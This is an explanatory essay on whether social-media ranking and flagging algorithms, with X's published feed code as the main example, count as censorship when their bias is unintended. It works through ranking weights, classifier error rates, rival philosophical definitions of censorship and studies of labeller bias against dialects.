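# Whether biased ranking and flagging algorithms are censorship when no one intends it

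## How posts are ranked and flagged, and the argument that this can be censorship

Social media platforms carry far more posts than anyone could read, so they use software to decide who sees which posts. A *ranking algorithm* scores posts to decide what each user sees first, later or never. A *flagging system* marks posts that probably break the rules, and the platform may then remove them, show them to fewer people or send them to a human reviewer. Showing a post to fewer people without removing it is called *demotion*. When a platform demotes or hides a user's posts without telling the user, people call this a *shadow ban*.

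Users have long suspected platforms of deliberately limiting the reach of some views. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, recalls that many conservatives felt Twitter was restricting their reach when Jack Dorsey ran it. Critics of Elon Musk, who bought the company in 2022 and renamed it X, now accuse it of increasing Musk's own reach and limiting that of opposing views. Another charge is that some speakers may lose their audience without anyone intending it, because the people who design these systems and label their training data may have prejudices that affect the results. Whether that is censorship depends partly on how the software works and partly on the definition of censorship.

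### Ranking

X's "For You" feed is a convenient example, because the company has published much of the code behind it. When a user opens the app, the system gathers a pool of candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. The pool held about 1,700 posts in the version that Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined. A machine-learning model then predicts, for each candidate, how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the products:

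score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the predictions in a score from the weights. A prediction of how a user will react can turn out right or wrong, while a weight, which sets how much a reaction is worth, is "a judgment made by the platform".

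X has changed how much each type of response counts in its ranking. Its 2023 code gave a like 0.5 points, a repost 1.0 and a reply 13.5. Li and Gao note that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0, and Social Media Today lists the like and the repost at their old values. Two hypothetical posts, with invented probabilities for how one viewer will respond, show what such a change does. Post A, a photograph of a village fair, gets many likes but few replies. Post B, a complaint about a new parking charge, gets fewer likes but more replies.

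| | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (photograph) | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.345 | 0.260 |
| Post B (complaint) | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.465 | 0.210 |

With the older weight, B scores 0.5 × 0.08 + 1.0 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.465 and comes first, but with the newer weight A does. The order flips when the reply weight crosses 7.5. People who write posts like B now have their posts ranked lower, even though the posts and the viewer's tastes are the same and whoever set the weight may never have thought about parking charges.

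Groups of posts differ in the reactions they draw. Li and Gao compared tweets about the 2024 US election that had attracted the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of that engagement for low-credibility sources and 46.4% for high-credibility sources, so the weight an algorithm gives to replies affects the two groups differently even though it isn't based on credibility. It is less clear how much this matters, because in their simulation of X's algorithm, changing the weights alone did little to narrow the gap in exposure between the groups and sometimes widened it.

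Small differences in score can determine whether a viewer sees a post, because a feed is short. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through the August code, describes one request in which scoring cuts a few thousand candidates to 50 and the viewer receives 35, so a post ranked 51st would not appear in that feed.

Weights can also be negative. Social Media Today gives −31 for a block, −43 for "not interested", −59 for a mute and −234 for a report. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of what people have already done. A post can therefore lose reach even if nobody has complained about it. For example, a one-in-a-thousand predicted chance of a report takes 0.234 off a post's score, which is nearly all that post A had. Many users misread the figures to mean that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5).

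The August code applies further rules after the sum. It multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the reader doesn't follow its author, which disadvantages authors with few followers most. Another rule can instead raise one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has described a bias that arose from the ranking formula without anyone choosing it. In a post quoted by 404 Media (2026), Bier wrote that the prediction of replies was the largest cause of "ragebait", because angry replies led the system to show people more of what had angered them. X then raised the reply weight for posts by friends, and Bier said ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. (Bier called the change a 15x boost, but the published code adds 15 points to the usual 5, which quadruples the weight.) A study of 715 X users points to the same weakness, which is that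 people react to posts they dislike and the formula counts those reactions. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) explains that the researchers surveyed users about their values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them.

### Flagging

Flagging usually starts with a *classifier*, a model that learns from labelled examples to sort posts into categories such as "hateful" and "not hateful". People called *labellers* mark the examples. The classifier gives each new post a score, say between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the post resembles the examples that labellers marked as hateful. The platform chooses a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, a post that scores 0.83 gets a flag and a post that scores 0.79 does not. The flag then triggers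 removal, demotion or human review, depending on how the platform has set it up.

A *false positive* is an acceptable post that the system flags, and a *false negative* is a rule-breaking post that it misses. The *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable posts that the system flags. It differs from the share of flags that are mistakes, which depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of a group's posts that break the rule, flagged or not.

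Suppose a group writes 10,000 posts and 200 of them break the rule, a base rate of 2%. The classifier catches 160 of the 200, but it also flags 294 of the 9,800 acceptable posts. Its false positive rate is only 3%, yet nearly two thirds of its 454 flags are mistakes. Suppose a second group also writes 10,000 posts, with a base rate of 10%, and the classifier's error rates stay the same. It flags 800 of the 1,000 rule-breaking posts and 270 of the 9,000 acceptable ones, 1,070 in all. The second group receives more than twice as many flags even though the error rates are the same for both groups, so flag counts alone cannot establish that a system is biased.

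Lowering the threshold catches more rule-breaking posts but also wrongly flags more acceptable ones. X makes this tradeoff differently depending on whether the viewer follows the author. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a visibility system separate from the ranker allows a post, puts it behind a warning or drops it, and 26 of its checks do not apply when the viewer follows the author. For viewers who don't, X uses a "high recall" spam classifier, which catches as much spam as possible but produces more false positives. The same post can therefore disappear from recommendations but stay visible to followers. An author whose posts were wrongly flagged this way would still hear from existing readers but gain no new ones, and might well call that a shadow ban.

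Flags can also affect a post's ranking score. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, notes on the code release of early December 2026, the X user Mick reports that X now checks whether posts are labeled as pushing people to reply. X says that predicted replies to a post with that label do not count. Without its reply points, post B in the example would fall from 0.210 to 0.060. Mick could not find the last switch in the public code and so could not confirm that the rule is live.

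The source of these labels is the least visible part of the system. In the code X published in September 2025, Bekavac and Mayer found that Grok, X's large language model, can attach 13 annotations to each post. Four filters can then remove posts that Grok marks as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The release includes the filters but does not define "spam", "low quality" or "slop", because the model applies those criteria internally. Bekavac and Mayer warn that such labels could systematically disadvantage some speakers or viewpoints and that outsiders cannot check, though they did not observe this happening. The published code leaves the Grok layer off by default, and X has not disclosed the settings it runs. One annotation records whether a post leans left or right. A comment in the code describes it as a statistic with no effect on recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing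 in the release to contradict that.

### What X published in 2026

X first released ranking code in March 2023. It published a new repository on 20 January 2026, ten days after Musk promised to open the code and to do so again every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). X said that in the new system it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Hand-engineered features are information that engineers chose to compute for the ranker, and heuristics are rules of thumb that engineers wrote into it. One heuristic in the 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with the paid blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else.

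Anyone who read that line could see whom it favoured. The 2026 ranker uses a transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies chatbots. From the record of what a user has liked, answered and shared, it predicts 15 actions. Eleven of them raise a post's score, and four (not interested, block, mute and report) lower it. If this model favoured some authors over others, the preference would lie in its learned parameters and in the behaviour from which it learned them, so no line of code would reveal it.

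People still make many of the decisions, including the choice of the 15 actions, the weights and the filters. The January description contained the formula but no values for the weights. An update of 15 May added Grox, a service with classifiers for spam, post categories and policy enforcement (X, 2026). X published the weights in August. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reprints a TechCrunch report on that release, which made the public code 10 to 15 times larger. X also announced a page called "Under the Hood", where users who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file of any labels on their account or posts.

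Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the published code, a general limit of such releases that Bekavac and Mayer stress. Platforms also adjust their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute observed after the 2023 release. According to Mick's record, the penalty for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December.

Complaints continued after the January release. In a news report on LexisNexis, users from across the political spectrum said that their reach had dropped sharply or that the new algorithm was censoring them.

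### The argument in four premises

The case for using that word where nobody intended the loss of reach runs as follows:

1. The people who build and train ranking and flagging systems have prejudices.
2. Those prejudices can reach the systems' outputs, even if nobody wants them to.
3. Outputs with such a tilt cost some speakers part of their audience.
4. Suppression of this kind is censorship even if nobody intended it.

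Therefore, biased ranking and flagging can be censorship when no one intends it.

"Build and train" covers the engineers who choose weights and thresholds, the staff who write the labelling criteria and the labellers who apply them. With a ranker like X's, it arguably covers ordinary users too, since the model learns from what they like and report. Anyone who uses the argument against a platform has to say whether users' prejudices count.

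Premises 1 to 3 are factual. Surveys and experiments can provide evidence on whether these people are prejudiced, and studies of labellers can provide evidence on whether their prejudices pass into a classifier. To show that a speaker lost an audience, one must compare the speaker's reach with what it would have been without the tilt. That comparison needs a standard, because *bias* here means a systematic tilt for or against some speakers or views, measured against a stated standard. For example, neither 13.5 nor 5.0 is the neutral weight for a reply, so the parking complaint's author cannot claim a loss without naming the ranking used as the baseline.

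Premise 4 is conceptual, so no audit of code could confirm or refute it. People who agree on every measurement might still disagree about the premise because they define censorship differently. Under an *intent-based definition*, an act is censorship only if someone tries to suppress content for certain reasons. Under an *effect-based definition*, suppression can be censorship because of what it does, whatever anyone intended. Someone who accepts the intent-based definition can still think the loss of audience is real, and even unjust, but call it *unintended suppression*, meaning a loss that a system causes for some speakers or views without anyone intending it.

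The conclusion is only that such censorship can happen. To establish that it happened in an actual case, one has to show that a particular prejudice affected a particular output and that certain speakers lost readers as a result. A drop in reach may have other causes, such as readers who dislike the posts or a rule that the platform adopted on purpose. Another possible cause is a change like the cut in the reply weight, which moved the parking complaint down the feed without any prejudice against people who write complaints.

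## Deciding what counts as censorship and whether it needs an intention

Premise 4, that unintended suppression can be censorship, depends on what the word means. Philosophers, sociologists and historians have proposed rival definitions, and five short cases help to tell them apart:

- A government bans a book because it criticises the government.
- A newspaper editor turns down a good article because the page is full.
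- A teacher takes marks off pupils who speak without raising their hands.
- A surgeon removes a patient's tonsils, and for some days the patient can't speak.
- A platform trains a classifier to remove abuse. The labellers mistook friendly expressions in one dialect for insults, so the classifier wrongly flags many acceptable posts in that dialect and the platform removes them. Nobody at the company had the dialect in mind.

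In *Private Censorship*, a philosopher's study of censorship by companies and individuals, J. P. Messina (2024) discusses versions of the editor, the teacher and the surgeon. Messina also considers the view that only states can censor, under which the book ban would be censorship and nothing a private platform does could be. The history of the word gives this view some support. Kemp, in *The Meaning of Censorship*, traces the modern sense to the nineteenth century, when "censorship" came to mean mainly official control of expression. Before that, it usually recalled the Roman censor, who ran the census and watched over public morals. But John Stuart Mill was already using the word in the nineteenth century for the pressure of public opinion. Against the state-only view, Messina points to the book burnings of 1933, which university students carried out on their own initiative and which nearly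 everyone would call censorship. Cohen and Cohen, in *The Possibility and Defensibility of Nonstate 'Censorship'*, add that if only governments could censor, the word "government" in "government censorship" would be redundant.

### Messina's definition

On Messina's first attempt at a definition, A censors B if A intentionally prevents B from expressing or accessing an idea, or imposes a burden on B to discourage B from doing so. The surgeon is not a censor on this definition, because the surgeon meant to remove the tonsils and the silence was a side effect. But the teacher and the editor are censors, because the teacher deliberately penalizes speaking out of turn and the editor deliberately keeps an article from readers. Messina finds it unnatural to call either a censor. He argues against keeping the definition and rejecting ordinary usage, because if every restraint on speech were censorship,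 it would be a mystery why anyone bothers to talk about censorship.

To find what is missing, Messina looks at cases that hardly anyone would dispute. North Korea's government controls the press and keeps most people off the internet. The United States jailed the socialist Charles Schenck for a wartime pamphlet that urged draftees to resist conscription. The network CBS cut a musical short about Chinese censorship from one of its dramas, and students burned books in 1933. In each case the censor had a reason for objecting to the content. Messina therefore defines censorship as the "attempted suppression of expressive content" on the grounds that it is dangerous, that it threatens moral, political or religious orthodoxy, or that it harms the material interests of whoever is suppressing it.

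The book ban meets this definition. The teacher's rule does not, because it is meant to keep order in the classroom and applies whatever a pupil wants to say. The editor's rejection does not meet it either, as long as the page really is full. Rejecting the article to avoid upsetting an advertiser would be censorship, even though the effect on the writer would be the same.

Unintended suppression fails Messina's definition of censorship on two counts, because nobody tried to keep the dialect's speakers from their audience and nobody judged the dialect dangerous, unorthodox or bad for business. The number of readers the speakers lost does not change this, since a loss of audience is neither necessary nor sufficient for censorship. The definition does not require censorship to succeed, and Messina counts Schenck's conviction as censorship even though it brought his argument far more readers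 than it would otherwise have had.

It is harder to decide whether removing an individual post is censorship. A customs officer who seizes a cookbook after mistaking it for a bomb-making manual has still tried to suppress it because it seemed dangerous. One can argue the same about a platform that removes a friendly post because its classifier scored it as abuse, though someone might object that nobody at the platform read the post, so nobody judged it. But the fact that the mistakes fall mostly on one dialect is clearly outside the definition, so a platform could censor a post written in the dialect without censoring the dialect itself.

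This argument applies less well to ranking. When X reduced the weight it gave to replies, the parking complaint in the earlier example moved down the feed, although no person or program had classified it as harmful.

Messina also separates whether an act is censorship from whether it is wrong. If, just before a tense political rally, CBS cut a scene that showed how to build a bomb, it would be censoring the scene and would probably be right to do so.

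For Cohen and Cohen, censorship occurs when one agent intentionally denies another some liberty to communicate, whatever the motive. They accept that a chair who makes people wait their turn, parents who quiet their children at bedtime and a journal editor who rejects a manuscript all censor, usually without doing anything wrong. Messina wanted to avoid these results. Unlike Messina, Cohen and Cohen don't count failed attempts. They also expressly rule out accidental censorship, so a neighbour whose lawnmower drowns out your conversation has restricted your speech but not censored you.

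The two definitions disagree about the teacher and the editor, but they agree that unintended bias is not censorship. The examples behind them support this conclusion less than they seem to. The surgeon and the lawnmower show that silencing someone is not enough to make a censor. They don't show that censorship requires intention, because they lack both intention and any response to what the person is saying. A biased classifier does respond to what people say, because its score depends on the content of the post. Messina's undisputed cases can't settle whether censorship requires intention or only a response to content, because they all involve people who acted on purpose, so a definition drawn from them was bound to include an attempt.

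### Definitions that need no intention

An example from copyright law separates effect from intention more clearly. In UChicago News' *What is the difference between ‘censorship’ and ‘information control’*, a historian describes a book that has come out in the United States but cannot be published in Australia until it appears in Britain. For Australian readers the effect is the same as a ban, although nobody disliked the ideas in the book. Cases like this make it appealing to define censorship by its effect on the people who go without.

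Several theorists go much further and find censorship in the ordinary conditions of speech. The literary theorist Stanley Fish told Lowe and Jonson (1998), in *There is no such thing as free speech*, that people who debate free speech wrongly start by imagining a seminar where people talk for the sake of talking, and treat any constraint as a departure from it. Fish thinks constraint comes first, because people speak for purposes, inside institutions, and those purposes already exclude some remarks. *Chronicles* quotes his conclusion that freedom of speech is "a conceptual impossibility". Messina expects that Fish would happily find censorship in the teacher's rule and the editor's rejection. On this view, the platform had to exclude some speech, and the dialect's speakers lost a struggle over which speech it would exclude.

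The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu located censorship in the structure of a *field*, his term for a social arena, such as academic philosophy or journalism, with its own positions, rewards and standards of seriousness. Robert Post's introduction to the Getty essay collection *Censorship and Silencing* (1998) quotes his phrase "censorship constituted by the very structure of the field". The better a field controls who may speak and in what form, the less it needs explicit prohibitions. Bourdieu's *Language and Symbolic Power* (1991) gives the example of the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who wrote about the "real dwelling plight" of mortals. Philosophers treat that phrase with a respect they would not give to the plain remark that the housing crisis is getting worse. No rule forbids the plain remark, but people who can't put their ideas into the accepted form tend to stay silent or be ignored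 by others in the field.

Bourdieu's account fits ranking better than it fits the removal of posts. A feed that rewards replies lets everyone post, but it favours whatever can be put in a form that people reply to. Authors can learn this and adjust without being ordered to. On Bourdieu's account, censorship comes from structure and requires no intention. This makes it hard to distinguish a biased feed from an unbiased one, because both have a structure.

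The philosopher Judith Butler, who also works in this tradition, is more careful with the word. As Post explains, Butler holds that some constraints exist before a speaker does. They determine what can count as intelligible speech, and so help to form the person who speaks. No one carries out this kind of repression. Butler suggests that "censorship" may be the wrong name for it and proposes *foreclosure*, to distinguish it from the explicit act of a state or another powerful actor. Boothroyd, in *The ends of censorship*, draws on Butler's earlier idea of "implicit censorship" but uses the word less cautiously. Boothroyd writes that any film results from decisions to keep some shots and cut others, so even the director's own version is a product of censorship. The dialect classifier doesn't fit foreclosure well, because the people it flags already speak intelligibly to one another, and the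 flag comes from outside after they have spoken.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer accepts that constraint is everywhere and asks why people still complain of censorship. *Silencing oneself, silencing others*, a 2019 survey of these debates by the anthropologist Candea, describes how Schauer's essay *The Ontology of Censorship* compares librarians with governments. Many Americans don't mind librarians choosing which books to stock, but they would mind the government telling librarians which ones to drop, though the same book may be missing from the shelf in both cases. Schauer concludes that to call something censorship is to say that the wrong people decided. People judge who should have authority over content on other grounds, such as expertise or the separation of powers.

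For the dialect case, this shifts the dispute away from what the engineers intended. If people who don't understand a dialect shouldn't decide which of its expressions are insults, then those who mark them are exercising authority they shouldn't have, however good their intentions. Candea suggests that people more readily accept silencing from experts who submit to strict limits themselves, as members of the French film classification board do when they refrain from value judgements about the films. Algorithms don't meet that standard in Candea's view, because they are wholly unaccountable.

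The historian Matthew Bunn reviewed much of this work in 2015 under the name *New Censorship Theory*. Candea reports Bunn's point that the theory has older roots in Marxism. Marx and his followers had long argued that lifting state censorship does not open public debate to everybody, because class, education and wealth still keep many people out. Zeeman (2026), in *modalities of censorship in history production*, quotes a passage in which Bunn says that the theory's real challenge is not to the validity of the concept of censorship. Zeeman proposes treating the old and new theories as different "language games", Wittgenstein's term for activities in which the same word is used differently. A lawyer needs a sharp boundary (and some statutes supply their own definition of "censor"), while a historian may learn more from a loose one. This explains why the dispute lasts, but anyone assessing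 a complaint still has to choose a definition and state it.

### What Cobbe means by algorithmic censorship

In *Algorithmic Censorship by Social Platforms* (2020), the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe uses "algorithmic censorship" for fully automated moderation that happens mainly *ex ante*, meaning that the system checks content as users upload it and can block it before anyone else sees it. Human moderators mostly review posts after users report them. Cobbe argues that automation lets a platform examine everything, including private messages, and act without waiting for a complaint.

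Cobbe distinguishes algorithmic censorship, which can suppress a message entirely, from decisions to "downrank" material, which shape what people see but generally leave it available. By this definition, a low score in X's feed is an exercise of power over speech but not algorithmic censorship. A shadow ban that only limits reach is not algorithmic censorship either. Cobbe also says that "censorship" is a descriptive term and that some censorship is necessary and beneficial.

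In Cobbe's account, the platform intends to suppress whatever it considers undesirable, often for commercial reasons such as pleasing advertisers or heading off regulation, but it need not intend to silence any particular group. Its systems can still suppress some groups more than others. Tumblr introduced a system in December 2018 to remove adult content, and Cobbe cites reports that it regularly misclassified innocent material and seemed to penalise LGBT users in particular. Cobbe also cites an analysis of hate-speech datasets and classifiers in which tweets by African-American users were up to twice as likely as other tweets to be labelled offensive. Cobbe writes that such errors risk "producing greater censorship" of marginalised groups. People who believe that a system is biased against them may also start to censor themselves, whether or not they are right.

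Cobbe can therefore call the dialect posts censored without accusing anyone of hostility to the dialect. The purpose belongs to the system as a whole, and the bias determines where it makes errors. This resembles the argument about the customs officer, but Cobbe adds that groups subjected to more errors are censored more.

### Objections to counting effects

Critics of the broad definitions complain that a word which covers every filter explains nothing. Dwyer, in *Censorship*, proposes a neutral definition of censorship as "the imposition of constraints". Taken literally, that would make even a surgeon a censor. Post objects in the Getty volume that broad definitions erase important differences. If power restrains everyone's speech all the time, James Joyce's struggle to publish *Ulysses* is the same kind of thing as a legal-aid client's difficulty being heard by a lawyer. Broad definitions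 also weaken the accusation of censorship, because showing that a classifier censors a dialect shows very little if spelling rules censor it too.

A defender of the broad view can answer that it was never meant as an accusation. Fish and Bourdieu want to explain what shapes speech, and for that purpose it helps to see an editor and a police officer as doing related work. But people who use the argument against a particular system want to conclude that something has gone wrong with it, and this answer gives up that conclusion.

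The philosopher Rae Langton offers a way to define censorship by its effects without calling everything censorship. Langton argues that pornography can silence women by changing how people hear them, so that a woman's "no" fails to register as a refusal. This argument doesn't require that pornographers intend to silence women. Yet Langton rejects the idea that censorship is everywhere. As Post reports, Langton thinks the word must refer to something discrete that people could remedy.

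A usable effect-based definition needs more than these two conditions, because the dialect classifier meets both but so would a broken telephone exchange in the one town where people speak the dialect, and few people would say that the exchange censors anyone. Under one version, a system censors if it sorts speech by content, if someone controls it and could correct it, and if it suppresses some speakers or views more than a stated standard can justify. This excludes the exchange, the surgeon, the teacher and the Australian copyright rule, because none of them sorts speech by content. It also excludes the editor with a full page, who sorts by content but doesn't suppress some speakers or views more than others. The book ban and the classifier still count as censorship.

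This definition of *biased sorting* has its own problems. A government that shuts down the internet for everyone doesn't sort anything, but most people would call the shutdown censorship, so biased sorting can only be one way of censoring alongside the deliberate kind. What counts as biased also depends on the standard, and the parties may disagree about that as much as they did about the word. The best argument against the definition is that most readers will take "censorship" as an accusation of intent, even when it describes the labellers' honest mistake. Messina, Cobbe and the Cohens all insist that the word can be neutral, but Candea observes that in practice people use it to mark silencing as illegitimate. Since an author who uses it for biased sorting should add that no one is accused of intending to censor, "unintended suppression" may be clearer.

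Another objection is that a feed has limited space, so any ranking will put somebody low. Messina makes the same point about editors, who have a limited number of pages to fill and will disappoint writers whatever they choose. This is a decisive reply to someone who complains only of a low position, but not to someone who complains of bias, because limited space determines how many posts rank low, not which ones.

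Suppose 1,000 acceptable posts, 100 of them in the dialect, compete for 50 places, and readers would like them all equally. Without bias, dialect posts would take 5 places on average. Now suppose a classifier wrongly removes 20 of the 100 dialect posts and 18 of the other 900. Dialect posts are then 80 of the remaining 962 and would take about 4.2 places on average. In both cases 950 posts go unseen, but the dialect's share of the audience has fallen by about a sixth. To answer the scarcity objection, however, the complainant must state and defend the assumption that readers would like the posts equally.

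Others object that a right to speak does not include a right to reach anyone. The Cohens argue that people excluded from a platform can still speak on the pavement, rent a billboard, buy radio time or write to a newspaper. They admit that these substitutes may cost more or work less well, but do not think this entitles anyone to use a company's property. Messina notes that every outlet that existed before Facebook still exists, and that the platforms have given billions of people an audience they did not have before.

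These arguments concern what platforms may do and don't change the definition of censorship, as the Cohens acknowledge. They treat the Comstock Act of 1873 as censorship because it banned "lascivious" material from the American mail, even though people could still hand it to one another in person. Having somewhere else to speak reduces the harm, but the restriction is still censorship. Messina's own starting point also includes stopping someone from *accessing* content. A reader who follows an author but never sees the author's posts has lost something, whether or not the author has a claim to an audience.

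Cobbe is less optimistic about how good the substitutes are, which is a factual question. A few companies now dominate the web, blogging has declined, and leaving the big platforms may be impractical for many people. Langton (2026), in *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, also challenges the principle, describing free speech as both the protection and the "enablement" of speech acts that matter. A speech act is something a person does with words, such as warning or protesting. If free speech includes being able to do these things, a system that leaves people free to post but hides their warnings can damage it. This argument has limits. In reply to Langton's earlier work, the philosopher Leslie Green argued that no one can complain of being silenced merely because an audience fails to take their words in the way they meant. The reach objection is right that nobody has a claim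 to a particular number of readers, but it doesn't rule out the more modest claim to have one's posts judged by the same standard as other people's.

### Whether a company can intend what its members do not

I have assumed so far that if no engineer, labeller or manager meant to suppress the dialect, nobody did. But intent-based definitions apply to companies as well as people, and a company might have intentions that none of its members share. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this possibility in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that a group that decides consistently, in light of the evidence and its earlier commitments, can't always follow the majority of its members on each question.

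A company's intentions can differ from those of its directors when they decide by vote. Suppose a platform's three directors agree to demote posts in a dialect if and only if the posts drive away advertisers, demoting them would bring the advertisers back, and the company's rules permit it. They vote on each condition separately and demote the posts if all three pass. If each director rejects a different condition, every condition still passes two to one, and the company demotes posts that no director thinks it should demote.

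| | Posts drive away advertisers | Demotion would bring them back | The rules permit it | Should the company demote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every director thinks that the company should leave the posts alone, but the procedure commits the company to demoting them. The company then suppresses content because it harms the company's material interests, which is censorship even on Messina's definition. One could object that the directors intended the result in a sense, because they accepted a procedure that might produce it. But the company demoted the posts for a set of reasons that no single director accepts.

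This makes it harder for a company to clear itself by showing that each employee meant well, but it doesn't turn the labellers' mistake into an intention. The directors' procedure dealt with the dialect and produced a reason for demoting it, whereas nothing in the classifier case did either. To attribute the tilt to the company's intentions, one would need evidence that the tilt guided the company's decisions. For example, if managers had learned of the tilt, rejected a free correction and recorded that they preferred a feed with less of the dialect, the company would be aiming at the suppression from then on. A company that learns of the tilt and merely neglects it has not made it an aim, though it may be to blame for foreseeable harm.

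Suppression can also be intended by someone other than the people who carry it out. *Tools for Thinking About Censorship*, a historian's essay, argues that most censorship is self-censorship and that outside powers deliberately cultivate most of that. A writer who drops a chapter out of fear may be doing what a regime wanted, even though the regime never touched the manuscript. Similarly, labellers could apply their instructions in good faith while whoever wrote the instructions meant to suppress the dialect, so evidence of the labellers' honesty would not show that the suppression was unintended.

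### The definitions applied to the cases

The table splits the dialect case in two because, under several definitions, the removal of a wrongly flagged post gets a different answer from the bias against the dialect. The editor, the school and the platform are assumed to be private. Schauer's answers depend on who ought to decide, so the table lists the ones most people would probably give.

| Definition | Book ban | Rejection for space | Hand-raising rule | Tonsillectomy | Removal of a wrongly flagged post | Tilt against the dialect |
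|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only states censor | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Messina, first attempt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Messina, final definition | Yes | No | No | No | Arguably | No |
| Cohen and Cohen | Yes, if it works | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Dwyer, taken literally | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fish | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Bourdieu | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
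| Schauer | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, if the labellers had no business judging the dialect | Same as for the post |
| Cobbe, algorithmic censorship | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Yes, if automated | Yes, as greater censorship of one group |
| Biased sorting | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, as part of the tilt | Yes |

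## Tracing how people's prejudices get into a system's output

An example with invented numbers shows how labelling mistakes like those in the dialect case can reduce a group's audience. Speakers of dialects A and B write 1,000 acceptable posts per dialect, and each post would normally get 100 views. Labellers wrongly mark 20% of the acceptable posts in dialect A as abusive and 10% of those in dialect B. A classifier trained on their labels repeats these mistakes at the same rates, and the platform halves the reach of every post the classifier flags.

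| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Views without any flags | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Acceptable posts wrongly flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Views lost, at 50 per flagged post | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of reach lost | 10% | 5% |

Speakers of dialect A lose twice as much of their reach as speakers of dialect B do. Their average post still gets 90 views, against 95 for dialect B, and few authors would notice that difference. The calculation assumes that the classifier copies its labellers exactly and that the rest of the system treats the dialects alike. In practice, people make other decisions before and after the labelling that can widen or narrow the gap.

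### Rules and examples

*Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) uses the term *specification bias* for bias in the choice of what a system takes as input and what it has to predict. A platform's rule against offensive posts, for example, doesn't specify who has to be offended. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports how online workers rated tweets in African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among Black Americans but not exclusive to them. Workers answered yes 26.9% of the time when asked whether a tweet was offensive to them personally, and 42.5% of the time when asked whether it could be offensive to anyone.

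Developers can look for this effect by having people label the same posts under two wordings of the rule. They can also write exceptions into the rule, such as for quotations or *reclaimed slurs*, which members of the insulted group use among themselves with pride or affection. Exceptions reduce guesswork for labellers, but they make the rule slower to apply and easier for abusers to evade.

Next, someone chooses the posts that labellers will see. One widely used set of about 25,000 tweets started from 1,000 terms in a database of hate speech. Labellers marked 83% of the tweets as offensive or hateful, so a classifier trained on the set has few harmless tweets to help it learn to tell friendly uses of a word from hostile ones. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) mentions another hate speech dataset in which a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist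 ones. A classifier could do well on that set by learning one person's habits.

Counting the examples by author, dialect and label exposes these imbalances, but correcting them can make a classifier worse. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) describes a classifier that wrongly flagged 4.4% of acceptable AAE tweets and 2.7% of acceptable tweets in *white-aligned English*, researchers' term for wording typical of white Americans. When the training set contained the same proportion of hate speech in each dialect, those rates rose to 6.2% and 7.7%. The gap changed direction and shrank only slightly, and overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 91.2%.

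### Labellers and their votes

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) investigated whether labellers' beliefs affect their labels. In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. In another, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a set that measures racist beliefs.

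In the first study, people who scored higher for racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation). They were only slightly more likely to call AAE posts racist. That correlation was 0.09, so differences in belief accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. In the second study, conservative labellers rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist. In the first study, Black and white labellers did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE posts, so recruiting more Black labellers would not necessarily have changed the labels.

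The same paper compared these ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the paper describes this part as a pilot study. Labellers' beliefs might produce such a pattern, but the comparison doesn't establish that they did.

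Labellers may not know the dialect, and telling them about it is an easy remedy. In the 2019 experiment, Sap and colleagues collected labels for 1,351 tweets and told some workers which dialect each tweet was probably in. The share of answers saying that an AAE tweet could offend someone fell from 42.5% to 33.1%, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may only have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The method also needs software that guesses the dialect, and labellers who become too lenient could let through real abuse.

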